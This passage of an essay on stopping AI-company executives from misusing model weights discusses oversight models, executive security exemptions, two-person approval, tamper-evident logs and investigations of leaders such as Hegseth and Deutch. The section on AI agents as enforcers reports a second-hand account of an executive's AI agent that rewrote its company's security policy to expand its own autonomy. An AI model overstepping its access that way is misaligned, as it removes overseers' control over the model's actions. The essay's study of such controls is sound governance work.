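The overseers didn't have an accurate picture of how serious these problems were in combination. They relied on a "contractor assurance system", under which the contractors assessed themselves and the agency checked the assessment system rather than the physical security itself. The DOE Office of Inspector General later noted that the agency had found that Y-12's system met expectations, although the system hadn't identified the problems that led to the break-in. A separate departmental review, which Exchange Monitor obtained through a freedom of information request, concluded that federal officials had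 given the contractors too much freedom and that self-assessment had misled the officials about the contractors' performance.

Even the inspection that followed nearly failed, because a federal inspector found a copy of the guards' test in the patrol vehicle of the guard-force official escorting him, the day before the guards were due to take it. The DOE Office of Inspector General reports that officials suspended testing and rewrote the questions. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) had found that oversight of foreign-owned contractors had a similar weakness, because it depended on the companies to report their own foreign dealings.

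An AI developer could mislead a monitor without lying. Its self-assessment could truthfully state that two people had approved every copy of the weights, without mentioning that the chief executive had chosen both approvers. To find that out, the monitor would have to pick some copies at random and ask the approvers what they had been told.

### Freedom from cost and schedule

The thinner patrols at Y-12 were a budget decision, and American nuclear power plants have a rule to guard against budget pressure. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations covers quality assurance, which means checking that people have built and maintained safety equipment properly. Under its first criterion, quality staff must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that someone has carried them out. They must also report to a level of management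 that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Slides hosted by the regulator quote this criterion (NRC, 2009), and the wording was the same in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a private site that tracks federal rules.

The quality staff remain company employees, and the company can organise itself as it likes, provided the regulator judges that the staff have the required freedom. This model is therefore the lightest of these and the easiest for an AI developer to adopt. Under a rule like Appendix B, a security chief at OpenAI could have told the executives who wanted faster tests that the release date was not a permissible reason to test without proper monitoring, and a regulator could have asked to see her reasons.

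However, Criterion I was written for managers trying to save money or meet a deadline. A chief executive who secretly copies a model for himself has a different motive, and a company could comply fully with the rule without giving its quality staff the right to inspect his account.

### When somebody dismisses the watchdog

An outside overseer also answers to someone. The US president, for example, can remove the inspectors general who investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and a reason. Congress tightened these requirements in 2022, after President Trump dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, according to The Washington Times (2025).

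In January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without the required notice, citing "changing priorities". Eight sued (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*) and asked for emergency relief, which Judge Ana Reyes refused the day they applied (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*). On 24 September she ruled that the president had broken the law but declined to reinstate them because they had not shown irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). He could lawfully dismiss them again by giving proper notice and reasons. Their claim for back pay was put on hold until the Supreme Court decided a case about the removal of a Federal Trade Commission member, according to PYMNTS.

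The inspectors general won the legal argument eight months after they had lost their offices, files and staff. A head of security with similar protection could also win only long after losing the job, and a company leader who wants to stop an investigation may be willing to pay damages a year later. The proxy agreement offers better protection because when an owner removes a proxy holder for misconduct, the removal doesn't take effect until a qualified successor has been identified. The owner therefore can't leave the post empty when it suits them.

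### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A government that oversees a developer may also be its customer, and the two can disagree over contract terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but its terms barred the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to require "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

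The department used two separate legal powers, so the dispute went to two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California held that one designation was unlawful retaliation and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing national-security work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

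Suppose Anthropic had been under something like a proxy agreement that February, with the Pentagon approving some of its directors and a Pentagon-approved chair deciding whether the company could dismiss its head of security. The Pentagon could have threatened to withdraw its approval from directors who sided with Amodei. The head of security would have had a duty to report attempts to tamper with the model, so she would have had to decide whether a change that made Claude refuse more military requests was tampering or ordinary product design. Whichever she chose, one side would have thought she was working for the other, and her colleagues would have had good reason not to tell her much.

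Still, the Pentagon said it feared hidden changes to a model, and a trusted outsider with access to the training records could have determined whether there were any. Neither side had such an outsider. The Pentagon could hardly have filled that role itself while it was threatening the company over the contract.

### A version for an AI developer

The overseer would therefore have to be a body that neither buys the developer's models nor negotiates how the government may use them, and it would need a sanction that the developer takes seriously. The contractor rules work because a defence firm can't survive without classified contracts, whereas Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it risked losing a $200 million contract. Revoking a developer's licence to train the largest models would be a stronger sanction, but requiring such a licence would also give the government much more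 power over the company, which is a reason to limit what the overseer can demand.

One way to set the limit is to list the events that the head of security must report, such as a copy of the weights made without the required approvals, an unrecorded change to a model's training, or an exception granted to an executive. The list would leave out product plans and employees' politics. She could then report a breach without telling the government about the company in general, and colleagues would know in advance what she had to report.

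The remaining rules can come largely from the proxy agreement, with changes to address threats from inside the company. The chief executive could not sit on the security committee or sign its report. The committee's chair would have to consent before anyone removed the head of security, cut her pay or reassigned her investigators, and the head would keep her access until a successor took over. Two outsiders would be safer than one, since a chair friendly to management could otherwise undo the arrangement. The outsiders would need their own engineers, who could read the logs directly and visit unannounced. Those engineers would also be insiders with access worth stealing, so the company would have to vet them and log their activity, as it does for everyone else.

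Existing proposals supply parts of this arrangement, but neither Forethought's contract terms nor Banerjee's outside audits would give an outsider a say over who runs security. A single outside inquiry, such as the investigation at OpenAI by the evaluation group METR, leaves the head of security with no outside contact once it ends.

California has gone furthest towards a duty to report. Its Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. But stealing a model's weights, or accessing them without authorisation, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a chief executive secretly took a copy home, that alone would not count, and he could also argue that his access was authorised.

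## Whether security rules bind executives

Companies often exempt their leaders from security rules, usually for harmless reasons such as letting them work on a plane. But these exemptions also help a leader who wants to misuse a model. A chief executive who took a copy home could sometimes argue truthfully that the company's rules allowed it.

### How executives become exempt

The most visible kind of exemption is a written exception, such as permission for a chief executive who travels a lot to read confidential documents on a personal tablet. Exceptions are common. Barracuda's *Security exceptions are increasing cybersecurity risk, survey finds* (2026) covers a survey of 200 American security leaders that was sponsored by the software vendor Replica Cyber. All of them worked for organisations that had granted exceptions in the past year. Some 63 per cent described these exceptions as formal,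 while 36 per cent said their organisation had used an informal workaround. Barracuda says the survey found that far too many exceptions are permanent. It also says that senior executives get them more easily, but it gives no figure for either claim.

Founders may also keep privileges from a company's early days. When the company has ten employees, a founder who writes half the code needs administrator access to everything, and nobody thinks of this as an exemption. Years later, the company may have thousands of employees and strict rules for new accounts, while the founder's old account still works because nobody had the job of closing it. People tend to keep access after they stop needing it. Ivanti's *Executive Security Spotlight* (2023) reports that 26 per cent of executives still had working passwords from a previous job.

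Other exemptions arise because employees are afraid to refuse. Ivanti points out that executives approve the security team's budgets and jobs, so staff hesitate to push back. They tell themselves they are making an exception "just this once", and are then embarrassed to enforce the rule. Intelligent CISO's *Checkmarx report finds 95% of CISOs face pressure to delay security issues* describes a 2026 study in which nearly all chief information security officers (CISOs) felt pressure to suppress or delay compliance-related security issues when deadlines were at stake. Checkmarx sells software-security tools, and its 2,350 respondents also included managers and developers. The figure does not show how many CISOs gave in.

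An executive who can change a security rule can avoid its restrictions without requesting an exception. For example, if a policy allows only research staff to open the training system, a chief executive can have it amended to include executives. An auditor who compares the access logs with the amended policy will then find no violation.

### How often executives ask

Ivanti, which sells IT and security software, surveyed more than 6,500 people in late 2022, including 454 executives. It found that 49 per cent of top executives had asked to bypass at least one security measure in the past year, although 96 per cent of leaders said executives at least moderately supported their organisation's security efforts. About a third of the executives admitted opening information they were not authorised to see, and nearly two-thirds of those said they could have edited it. At an AI developer, an executive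 with such access could alter a model as well as copy it.

An earlier survey found even more requests. In 2020 the mobile-security company MobileIron surveyed 300 IT decision-makers and 50 top executives, and 74 per cent named top executives as the group most likely to ask for relaxed rules. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *C-Level Executives the Weakest Link in Organizations’ Mobile Security*, 76 per cent of the executives had asked to bypass security protocols. With only 50 executives, sampling error alone could put that figure off by about 12 percentage points either way. Ivanti bought MobileIron later that year, so both surveys come from companies that sell similar products.

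Many executives use AI tools without asking for approval. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports a TrustedTech study in which 65 per cent of decision-makers used AI tools their company had not approved, compared with 31 per cent of more junior employees. This gap may partly reflect that executives have less to fear from admitting it. CIO Dive reports that in a survey for the software company Nitro, with more than 1,000 responses, over two-thirds of top executives admitted using such tools in the past three months.

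These surveys mostly concern phones, passwords and convenient software. They are good evidence that executives expect flexibility, but weak evidence about how many would try to take model weights. Ivanti recommends fixing the least obtrusive risks first and avoiding unnecessary conflict with leadership. That may well get a chief executive to stop sharing passwords, but a security team that avoids conflict will not stop one who is determined to copy a model.

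### Hegseth's Signal messages

On 15 March 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told a Signal group chat when American aircraft would strike Houthi forces in Yemen. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) investigated and reported in December that the commander in charge had sent Hegseth the plan the evening before the strikes, in an email marked secret. Hegseth sent his message from his personal phone about two hours before the strikes began, and it repeated launch times and aircraft types from the plan.

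The inspector general found that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the details. He outranks every other official in the department who can classify information, and only the president can overrule him. Hegseth said he had decided, "in my sole discretion", that the details either were not classified or could safely be declassified. But the inspector general concluded that Hegseth had broken a separate instruction, which bars staff from using personal phones for official business and from sending non-public information, classified or not, over unapproved apps.

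Hegseth could avoid the secrecy rule by deciding to declassify the information himself. An official at the command that wrote the email knew of no request to declassify it. The messaging rule still bound him because it did not depend on his judgement. The report cleared him at most on classification, though Defense One (2025) reports that his spokesman called it a "TOTAL exoneration".

Investigators had trouble getting evidence. Hegseth declined an interview, sent a written statement and refused access to his phone. The department also withheld a fuller transcript compiled by the White House, saying it had not created the document. Federal law gave Hegseth 20 days to copy his messages to an official account, but a setting chosen by another participant deleted the strike messages after seven days. The inspector general had to rely partly on the transcript published by *The Atlantic*, the journalist's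 magazine.

The DoD Office of Inspector General found that Hegseth's messages had created a risk to the mission and to American pilots. But its only recommendation went to a security office at the military command and concerned how staff mark classified paragraphs. It treated Hegseth's conduct as one instance of a department-wide problem that better training for senior officials would address. In 2021, the office had found the director of a Pentagon technology unit using an unauthorised messaging app, and had recommended that the secretary of defense take appropriate action. Hegseth's only superior was the president, who has dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). The dismissals did not necessarily influence the report, in which the office clearly found that Hegseth broke the rules. But the case shows how hard it is to find someone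 who can act on a finding against a leader.

It was also unclear who could grant an exception. A 2023 memorandum gave the final decision to the department's chief information security officer. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) found that a revision of the messaging instruction, dated three days before Hegseth's message, left out this provision. The instruction still let the heads of the department's component organisations approve exceptions, but gave no procedure for doing so. The department's information office admitted the confusion and agreed to fix it.

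Hegseth's staff had also adapted the security arrangements to suit him. Phones were not allowed in his secure office, so at his request, his military assistant had technicians connect a keyboard, mouse and monitor there to his personal phone outside. The technicians said the system complied with the rules. It may have been a reasonable solution, but officials removed it by late April, and the inspector general could not determine whether it had complied.

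### Counting approvals

A two-person approval rule at an AI developer prevents a leader from copying the model weights on their own authority. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people. Whether such a rule binds a chief executive depends on how many of the approvals the executive controls.

Suppose five people may approve a copy of the weights, any two approvals are enough, and the chief executive can dismiss all five. The rule stops an engineer from acting alone. It might also deter the chief executive, since two people would know about any copy he ordered, but it doesn't bind him, because he can command five approvals and needs only two. A rule can bind a leader only if it requires more approvals than the leader can give or command.

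If the board alone can appoint or dismiss two of the five approvers, the chief executive still commands the other three and can get both required approvals from them. The company can prevent this by requiring four approvals, or by requiring that at least one of the two approvals come from an approver whom only the board can dismiss.

| Who can dismiss the five approvers | Approvals required | Approvals the chief executive commands | Does the rule bind him? |
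|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive can dismiss all five | Any two | Five | No |
| Board protects two | Any two | Three | No |
| Board protects two | Any four | Three | Yes |
| Board protects two | Two, including one protected approver | Three, but none from a protected approver | Yes |

The last arrangement is probably the best for daily work, because an engineer with a good reason needs only two signatures. But the chief executive needs to win over only one of the two protected approvers. If, for illustration, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving in, his chance of succeeding is 19 per cent. Requiring both to approve would cut it to 1 per cent, but then one person's illness could hold up every legitimate copy.

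The chief executive could also get around the rule by adding a sixth approver whom he controls, or by ordering an administrator to lower the number of approvals required. Changing the list of approvers or the threshold should therefore require at least the same approvals as copying the weights.

Sometimes a subordinate can enforce a limit after a leader has ignored it. Ivanti recounts how the principal of a Florida charter school wrote a $100,000 cheque to someone she thought was Elon Musk or his representative, although she needed the board's approval for anything above $50,000. The school's business manager cancelled the cheque before the fraudsters could cash it. An AI developer can't recall a copy of a model that has left the company, so it has to enforce its limit beforehand.

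Meta requires even senior vice-presidents to get approval before entering its Superintelligence Lab's building. This rule binds them as long as they cannot dismiss or overrule whoever approves their visits. Constantin reports that OpenAI uses turnstiles and puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It is unclear from these accounts whether a chief executive could have the rules changed for himself.

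### Exceptions that expire

A company cannot avoid all exceptions to its security rules, but it can keep a register of them. Each entry should give the rule, the person exempted, the reason, the approver and an expiry date. The exemption should end automatically on that date unless someone renews it. Without automatic expiry, a security officer has to revoke an executive's exemption, which is harder than not granting it in the first place.

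Expiry dates also keep the register short enough to read. A company that grants ten exceptions a month and never ends them will have 600 in force after five years. If each lasts three months without renewal, it will have only about 30 at any time. Directors could read the entries for executives each quarter, and would notice if the same person kept renewing the same exception. The security function should send the register directly to the board, because a chief executive who edits the board's papers could leave out his own entries.

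A register of exceptions will not contain informal workarounds or a founder's forgotten administrator account. The security function has to compare the register with what people did to find these. If the chief executive accessed the model weights without meeting the usual conditions, and the register lists no matching exception, someone must explain why. An annual check of every account with administrator access, starting with the oldest, would find most leftover privileges.

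### Logs that a leader cannot rewrite

That comparison is only as reliable as the logs. A chief executive who cannot avoid creating an entry may be able to order someone to delete it. A tamper-evident log makes such a change visible, usually by linking the entries with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a text. Changing even a comma produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody has a practical way of finding another text with the same one. The links work like this:

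1. The system records the first event, such as an engineer opening the weights at nine o'clock, and calculates a hash of that entry.
2. It attaches that hash to the second entry and calculates a new hash from both.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. An auditor repeats the calculations. If someone has changed or removed an old entry, the results stop matching from that point.

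A leader who controls the whole log could have every later hash recalculated to make an altered log consistent again. To prevent this, the system can send its latest hash each day to someone outside the leader's control, such as an auditor who works for the board. A rewritten log would not match the hashes the auditor already holds. A hash does not reveal the log's contents, so the company can share it without exposing secrets.

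The hashes show that someone altered the log, but they cannot restore the missing entry. The company needs a full copy stored where neither the leader nor the leader's subordinates can delete it. Hegseth's messages show why the system should make the copy immediately and automatically. The copy will contain confidential material about executives, so the board could require a committee's consent before anyone reads it.

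Hash chains do not help with events that the system never recorded, so nobody, including the head of security, should be able to switch off logging without a second person's approval. Engineers sometimes need to interrupt logging for maintenance, but they can get that approval, state how long the work will take and have logging restart automatically. Again, the number of approvals required must exceed the number a leader can command. The outside copy should also show when logging stopped, so that people ask about a gap even if nobody announces it.

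### AI agents as enforcers

An AI agent could refuse some requests that employees find hard to refuse. When someone asks to copy the weights, the agent would check the register, count the approvals and log the request. If an approval was missing, it would refuse, whether the request came from an intern or a founder. Unlike an employee, it would have no career for the chief executive to threaten and would feel no embarrassment about enforcing the same rule repeatedly.

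Forethought recommends that AI systems used for research refuse to help anyone circumvent security or insert a secret loyalty. A chief executive who no longer needed an engineer's help to tamper with a model would still need help from the company's AI systems.

All this depends on who can change the agent's instructions. If the chief executive can order someone to rewrite them, the agent's approval counts as one he commands. If he replaced five frightened employees with five agents under his control, he would still have all five approvals, and he might need to change only one set of instructions to get them. An AI developer also trains the models its agents run on, so he could have the model replaced instead. Changing either should require approvals from people he cannot command.

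The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use* gives a second-hand account of an AI agent that inherited an executive's access. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said in 2026 that the agent, which belonged to the head of a Fortune 50 company, had rewritten the company's security policy to expand its own autonomy. The agent had passed every credential check, and the company discovered the change by accident. If the account is accurate, the checks confirmed that the agent had access but not that anyone had approved the new policy.

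Ordinary software is better than an AI agent for applying fixed rules, such as counting signatures, because nobody can persuade it with a plausible story. Agents are more useful for requests that need some judgement, such as whether the reason for an exception makes sense. They could also make the rules quicker to follow, and an executive who gets an answer in seconds has less reason to demand a way round the system. Forethought argues that safeguards are harder for a leader to remove if they work efficiently and people have made a convincing case for them.

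### Overriding a rule in an emergency

The strongest practical objection to requiring a second approver is that it could delay the response to an emergency. If intruders are copying the weights out of a data centre at three in the morning, the company could lose its model while an engineer looks for someone to approve the response.

In an emergency, one person should be able to disconnect the data centre, because doing so reduces access and the company can reverse it later. Emergencies that require more access are harder to handle, such as when the chief executive might need to move the weights to a safer site immediately. A recorded override would let him act first, provided that the system logged his reason, alerted the head of security and a director, and ended his extra access after a few hours. People he could not dismiss would then review what he did.

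The Pentagon's messaging rule already has an emergency exception of this kind. Staff may use an unapproved account only for an emergency or other critical mission need, when official means are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, and when it serves the government's mission. They must also forward a copy of the messages to an official account within 20 days. Hegseth would have struggled to show that official means were inadequate, because he was in a secure room with several approved means of communication. But the inspector general reported more than eight months later and recommended no action against him. A review like that would do little to deter a leader from inventing an emergency.

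A review after an emergency override, however quick or severe, could not recover weights that had already left the company. A developer should therefore exclude a few irreversible actions from emergency override, including sending the weights outside the company and destroying the only copy of a log. If the protected approvers take turns being on call, the chief executive could phone the one on duty, explain the emergency and get a second approval within minutes.

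## Investigating an executive or the head of security

Approval rules and access logs may show that a chief executive copied the model weights without permission, but nearly everyone who would normally investigate works for the chief executive.

### From the first report to the outcome

Suppose a systems administrator tells her manager, the security team or a hotline that the chief executive had a model's weights copied to a private server. If the person who receives the report assumes it is a misunderstanding, they may ask the chief executive about it, which warns him before anyone has secured the evidence.

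Someone then has to open a formal case, so that a named person is responsible for it and others can see how long it is taking. The investigators will need the access logs, the server, and the chief executive's laptop and phone. The IT department controls most of this evidence, and the chief executive controls the rest.

The company's lawyers advise on what to do with the evidence. They represent the company, not the chief executive, but he usually hires the general counsel, who may have taken his instructions for years. The company also holds the right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential, so whoever runs the company can normally decide whether outsiders see the findings. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the chief executive broke a rule, what to do about it, and whether to tell the directors, the authorities and the administrator.

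A case can stall at any of these points even if nobody tries to suppress it. As a hypothetical example, if a case must pass through six people and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of moving it along, only about 26 per cent of cases will reach an outcome.

### John Deutch's home computers

*Improper Handling of Classified Information by John M. Deutch* (Snider and Seikaly, 2000) found that Deutch, director of the CIA from May 1995 to December 1996, had written large volumes of highly classified material on computers that the agency had set up for unclassified material only. He did this although he knew the rule against it and had attended a briefing on computer attacks. The computers were in his offices and at his homes in Maryland and Massachusetts, and all of them had modems. The report also describes how the agency responded. Snider was the CIA's inspector general, and Seikaly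 ran his investigations.

When he resigned, Deutch asked to keep the computers, which also held his personal financial records. Two agency lawyers, one of them the deputy to general counsel Michael O'Neil, had doubts about this. O'Neil told his deputy to help draw up an unpaid consulting contract that would make the loan legal. The other lawyer wrote a record of the affair, which both lawyers signed. He sealed the only copy in an envelope and kept it from O'Neil, because he expected an investigation.

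On 17 December 1996, three days after Deutch left office, a computer security officer went to the Maryland house to check the machine before the loan. He found six files that looked sensitive or classified. He phoned an administrator, who told him to wait, although normal practice was to seize the equipment at once. The administrator consulted Nora Slatkin, the agency's executive director, who referred him to O'Neil. O'Neil asked for copies of the files and told Deutch about the discovery.

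Deutch kept four memory cards until 23 December. Technicians later found 1,083 erased items on one card and signs that someone had reformatted another. The last activity on both was dated 20 December. The technicians couldn't read two-thirds of the data on a third card. On 21 December, Deutch had paged an agency contractor because one card would not let him delete files. He told the inspector general's staff that he had gone through the cards to remove personal information. He may have removed nothing else, but investigators should not have to rely on a suspect's account to establish that.

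The agency's security investigators opened a case on 6 January 1997, with Slatkin's approval. O'Neil kept the four cards in his safe until 3 February. Richard Calder, the senior official overseeing the inquiry, recalled trying three or four times to get them, and O'Neil's deputy said, "We had to hammer O'Neil". O'Neil said he had never refused. Technicians recovered 42 complete classified documents and 32 fragments, some of them Top Secret. To protect Deutch's privacy, a single official read all 17,000 pages of recovered text.

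Nobody interviewed Deutch during this inquiry. In March, Calder told the chief investigator that he would not be the one to do it, and later explained that the task called for someone politically sensitive. In May the investigators submitted a list of questions and stopped work because they had no access to Deutch. Slatkin said she gave the final report to George Tenet, Deutch's successor, but Tenet did not remember seeing it. By mid-August staff had destroyed some of the original storage media. Slatkin and O'Neil left the agency that autumn, and O'Neil's deputy said the case "ran out of steam".

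O'Neil's office sent the Justice Department about 200 reports of possible crimes a year, but none about Deutch. O'Neil's deputy thought that Deutch, who had issued the rules on classified material, could waive them for himself. O'Neil phoned the FBI's general counsel, who did not regard the call as a report of a crime. Snider and Seikaly concluded that O'Neil and his deputy should have filed such a report.

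The agency had just treated another senior official very differently. In November 1996 it found that he had written classified documents on computers he also used to visit internet sites. Its lawyers reported him to the Justice Department the day after security staff referred the case to them. The agency later demoted him, suspended him for 30 working days without pay, and briefed Congress. O'Neil's deputy saw a major distinction between the two cases because Deutch had a safe at home and permission to take secrets there, but a safe does not protect files on a computer with a modem.

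Frederick Hitz, then inspector general, heard about Deutch's files in December 1996 but left the matter to the security staff. In February 1998, the chief investigator complained to one of Hitz's staff about the missing interview, wrongly assuming that Hitz's office was already investigating. The office opened its own investigation only after that complaint, and the official notifications followed.

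| Who needed to know | Who told them | Date | Delay after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Inspector general's office | 19 March 1998 | 15 months |
| President's Intelligence Oversight Board | Inspector general's office | 8 May 1998 | Nearly 17 months |
| Intelligence committees in Congress | Tenet | 2–3 June 1998 | 17 months |
| Pentagon, whose secrets were among the files | Inspector general's office | 17 June 1998 | 18 months |

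The delay also prevented the appointment of an independent prosecutor under a federal law that then covered CIA directors until a year after they left office. For this director, that year had ended in December 1997. The Pentagon did not open an inquiry until February 2000, according to The Times (2000).

Attorney General Janet Reno declined to prosecute Deutch in April 1999 but suggested that the CIA review his security clearance, which he still held. The CIA (1999) announced on 20 August that it had suspended the clearance, 32 months after the discovery. In May 2000 the agency disciplined six current and former senior officials for mishandling the inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Reprimands 6 for Actions in Deutch Investigation*. By then a prosecutor was re-examining the case and seemed to favour a misdemeanour charge, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. President Clinton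 pardoned Deutch in January 2001.

The officials involved could each hold someone else responsible. Slatkin said the decisions belonged to Tenet, and Tenet said nobody had raised the question of telling the Justice Department. Slatkin worried that she and O'Neil might appear to need to withdraw because they were close associates of Deutch, but she continued to coordinate the matter. She denied interfering. Deutch had left office when the officer found the files, so he could no longer dismiss any of these people. A chief executive still running the company would be harder to investigate.

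### Taking the case away from colleagues

Under a rule of automatic referral, whoever receives an allegation against an executive or the head of security must send it to a committee of independent directors within a day, without first deciding whether it is serious. If the rule removes two of the six people in the earlier example, the share of cases that reach an outcome rises from 26 to 41 per cent. The directors will also get trivial and malicious complaints, which they can close quickly as long as they record why.

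Anyone the complaint names should withdraw from handling it. That would not have been enough at the CIA, where the original allegation concerned only Deutch, so the rule also has to cover the suspect's appointees and close friends. At a founder-led developer, this could disqualify nearly every executive and some directors, which is a good reason to bring in an outside law firm. The committee should hire the firm itself and choose one that does no other work for the company, because a firm that wants the company's regular business has a reason not to embarrass its chief executive.

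Someone outside the suspect's authority should copy the evidence before any debate about privacy begins. The CIA's technicians eventually copied the devices and worked from the copies, but by then Deutch had kept the cards for six days. A forensic firm under contract to the board could make the copies on the first day, and a neutral reviewer could then set aside personal files such as bank statements and family letters.

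Complaints about the security team need a separate reporting channel. If the head of security is the suspect, the team's investigators would be examining the person who sets their pay. They might also be able to read staff messages and work out who wrote an anonymous complaint. These complaints should therefore go to the directors' committee or the head of internal audit through a channel outside the company's own systems, and the head of security should have no access to the case file.

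A deadline would make it harder for a case to lapse without a decision, as Deutch's did. A committee could be required to explain the delay to an outside monitor if it has not reached a written decision within, say, 90 days.

### The outside review of Altman's dismissal

OpenAI used some of these methods after its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. According to OpenAI (2023), two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review and chose the law firm WilmerHale after interviewing several firms. Neither had been on the board that dismissed Altman, so they were not reviewing their own decision. But both had joined the board under the deal that brought him back. They hired WilmerHale on 8 December, more than two weeks after his reinstatement, when a finding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis.

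WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared its full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board.

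That wording would fit both trivial failings and serious ones that still left the directors a choice. OpenAI did not publish which of Altman's statements the old board had doubted, or whether the doubts were justified. The lawyers concluded that the old board's public statement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately recounted its reasons. That finding confirms what the directors believed without establishing that they were right. Before Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman went to trial in 2026, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had still not made WilmerHale's report public.

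In Musk's lawsuit, *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to tell the jury that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which it relied. The judge reasoned that using the review to bolster OpenAI's position would require a "mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not find that the review was biased. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among several witnesses at the trial who spoke of concerns about Altman's truthfulness.

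A developer can have legitimate reasons not to publish such a report in full. Witnesses speak more freely in confidence, and a developer that publishes a law firm's report can lose legal protection for the underlying material. It could still publish each allegation with the finding on it, and give the full report in confidence to an outside body such as the state attorney general.

### Legal protection for AI staff

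After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an anonymous reporting channel. Under the text published by FindLaw, certain employees can use it to report catastrophic risks or breaches of the state's AI transparency rules. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

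If a report accuses an officer or director, the company has no duty to share it with that person, but the law does not forbid sharing it. The law also does not specify who investigates, so a complaint about the chief executive could go to someone he can dismiss.

The protection against retaliation is stronger. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also grant temporary relief, so unlike the dismissed inspectors general, she may not have to wait for a final ruling.

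The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the law. Contractors are not protected, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. Only staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents can claim protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, though on a broad reading this group includes anyone who works on information security. The risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes cyberattacks and killings that a human directs a model to carry out, so an engineer who feared that her chief executive would misuse a model might not be protected.

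An employee who wants to report an executive may be better off citing a breach of the company's own safety framework. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and according to the institute, any employee who reports a breach to the authorities is protected. If a developer's framework barred anyone from copying the weights without two approvals, staff could report a chief executive who broke that rule, and they would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

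It is too early to judge how much staff use the law. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce anonymised annual reports on employees' disclosures, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The disclosures themselves are exempt from public records requests, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day but will add little whistleblower protection. The original version protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Lawmakers removed that section in amendments signed on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's general whistleblower law still applies, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it broader than California's because it covers contractors and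 dangers to public health.

In the European Union, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which they can answer questions without giving their names. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to give feedback on follow-up measures within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. EU protection against retaliation has covered these reports only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on the same date. The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures for its use.

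The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the models that pose the greatest risks, so a leader's secret copy of the weights could be a reportable breach. An engineer in San Francisco could probably report it to EU regulators, but she would struggle to enforce European employment protection against an American employer.

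## Corporate security departments turned on critics

A leader who can stop a security investigation can usually also start one, including against a critic. Security departments have trained investigators, access to private information and good reasons to work in secret, all of which a leader can use against that critic. The best-documented examples come from eBay, Hewlett-Packard and Credit Suisse, because the police, Congress or a regulator later brought many of the details to light.

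### eBay and the newsletter

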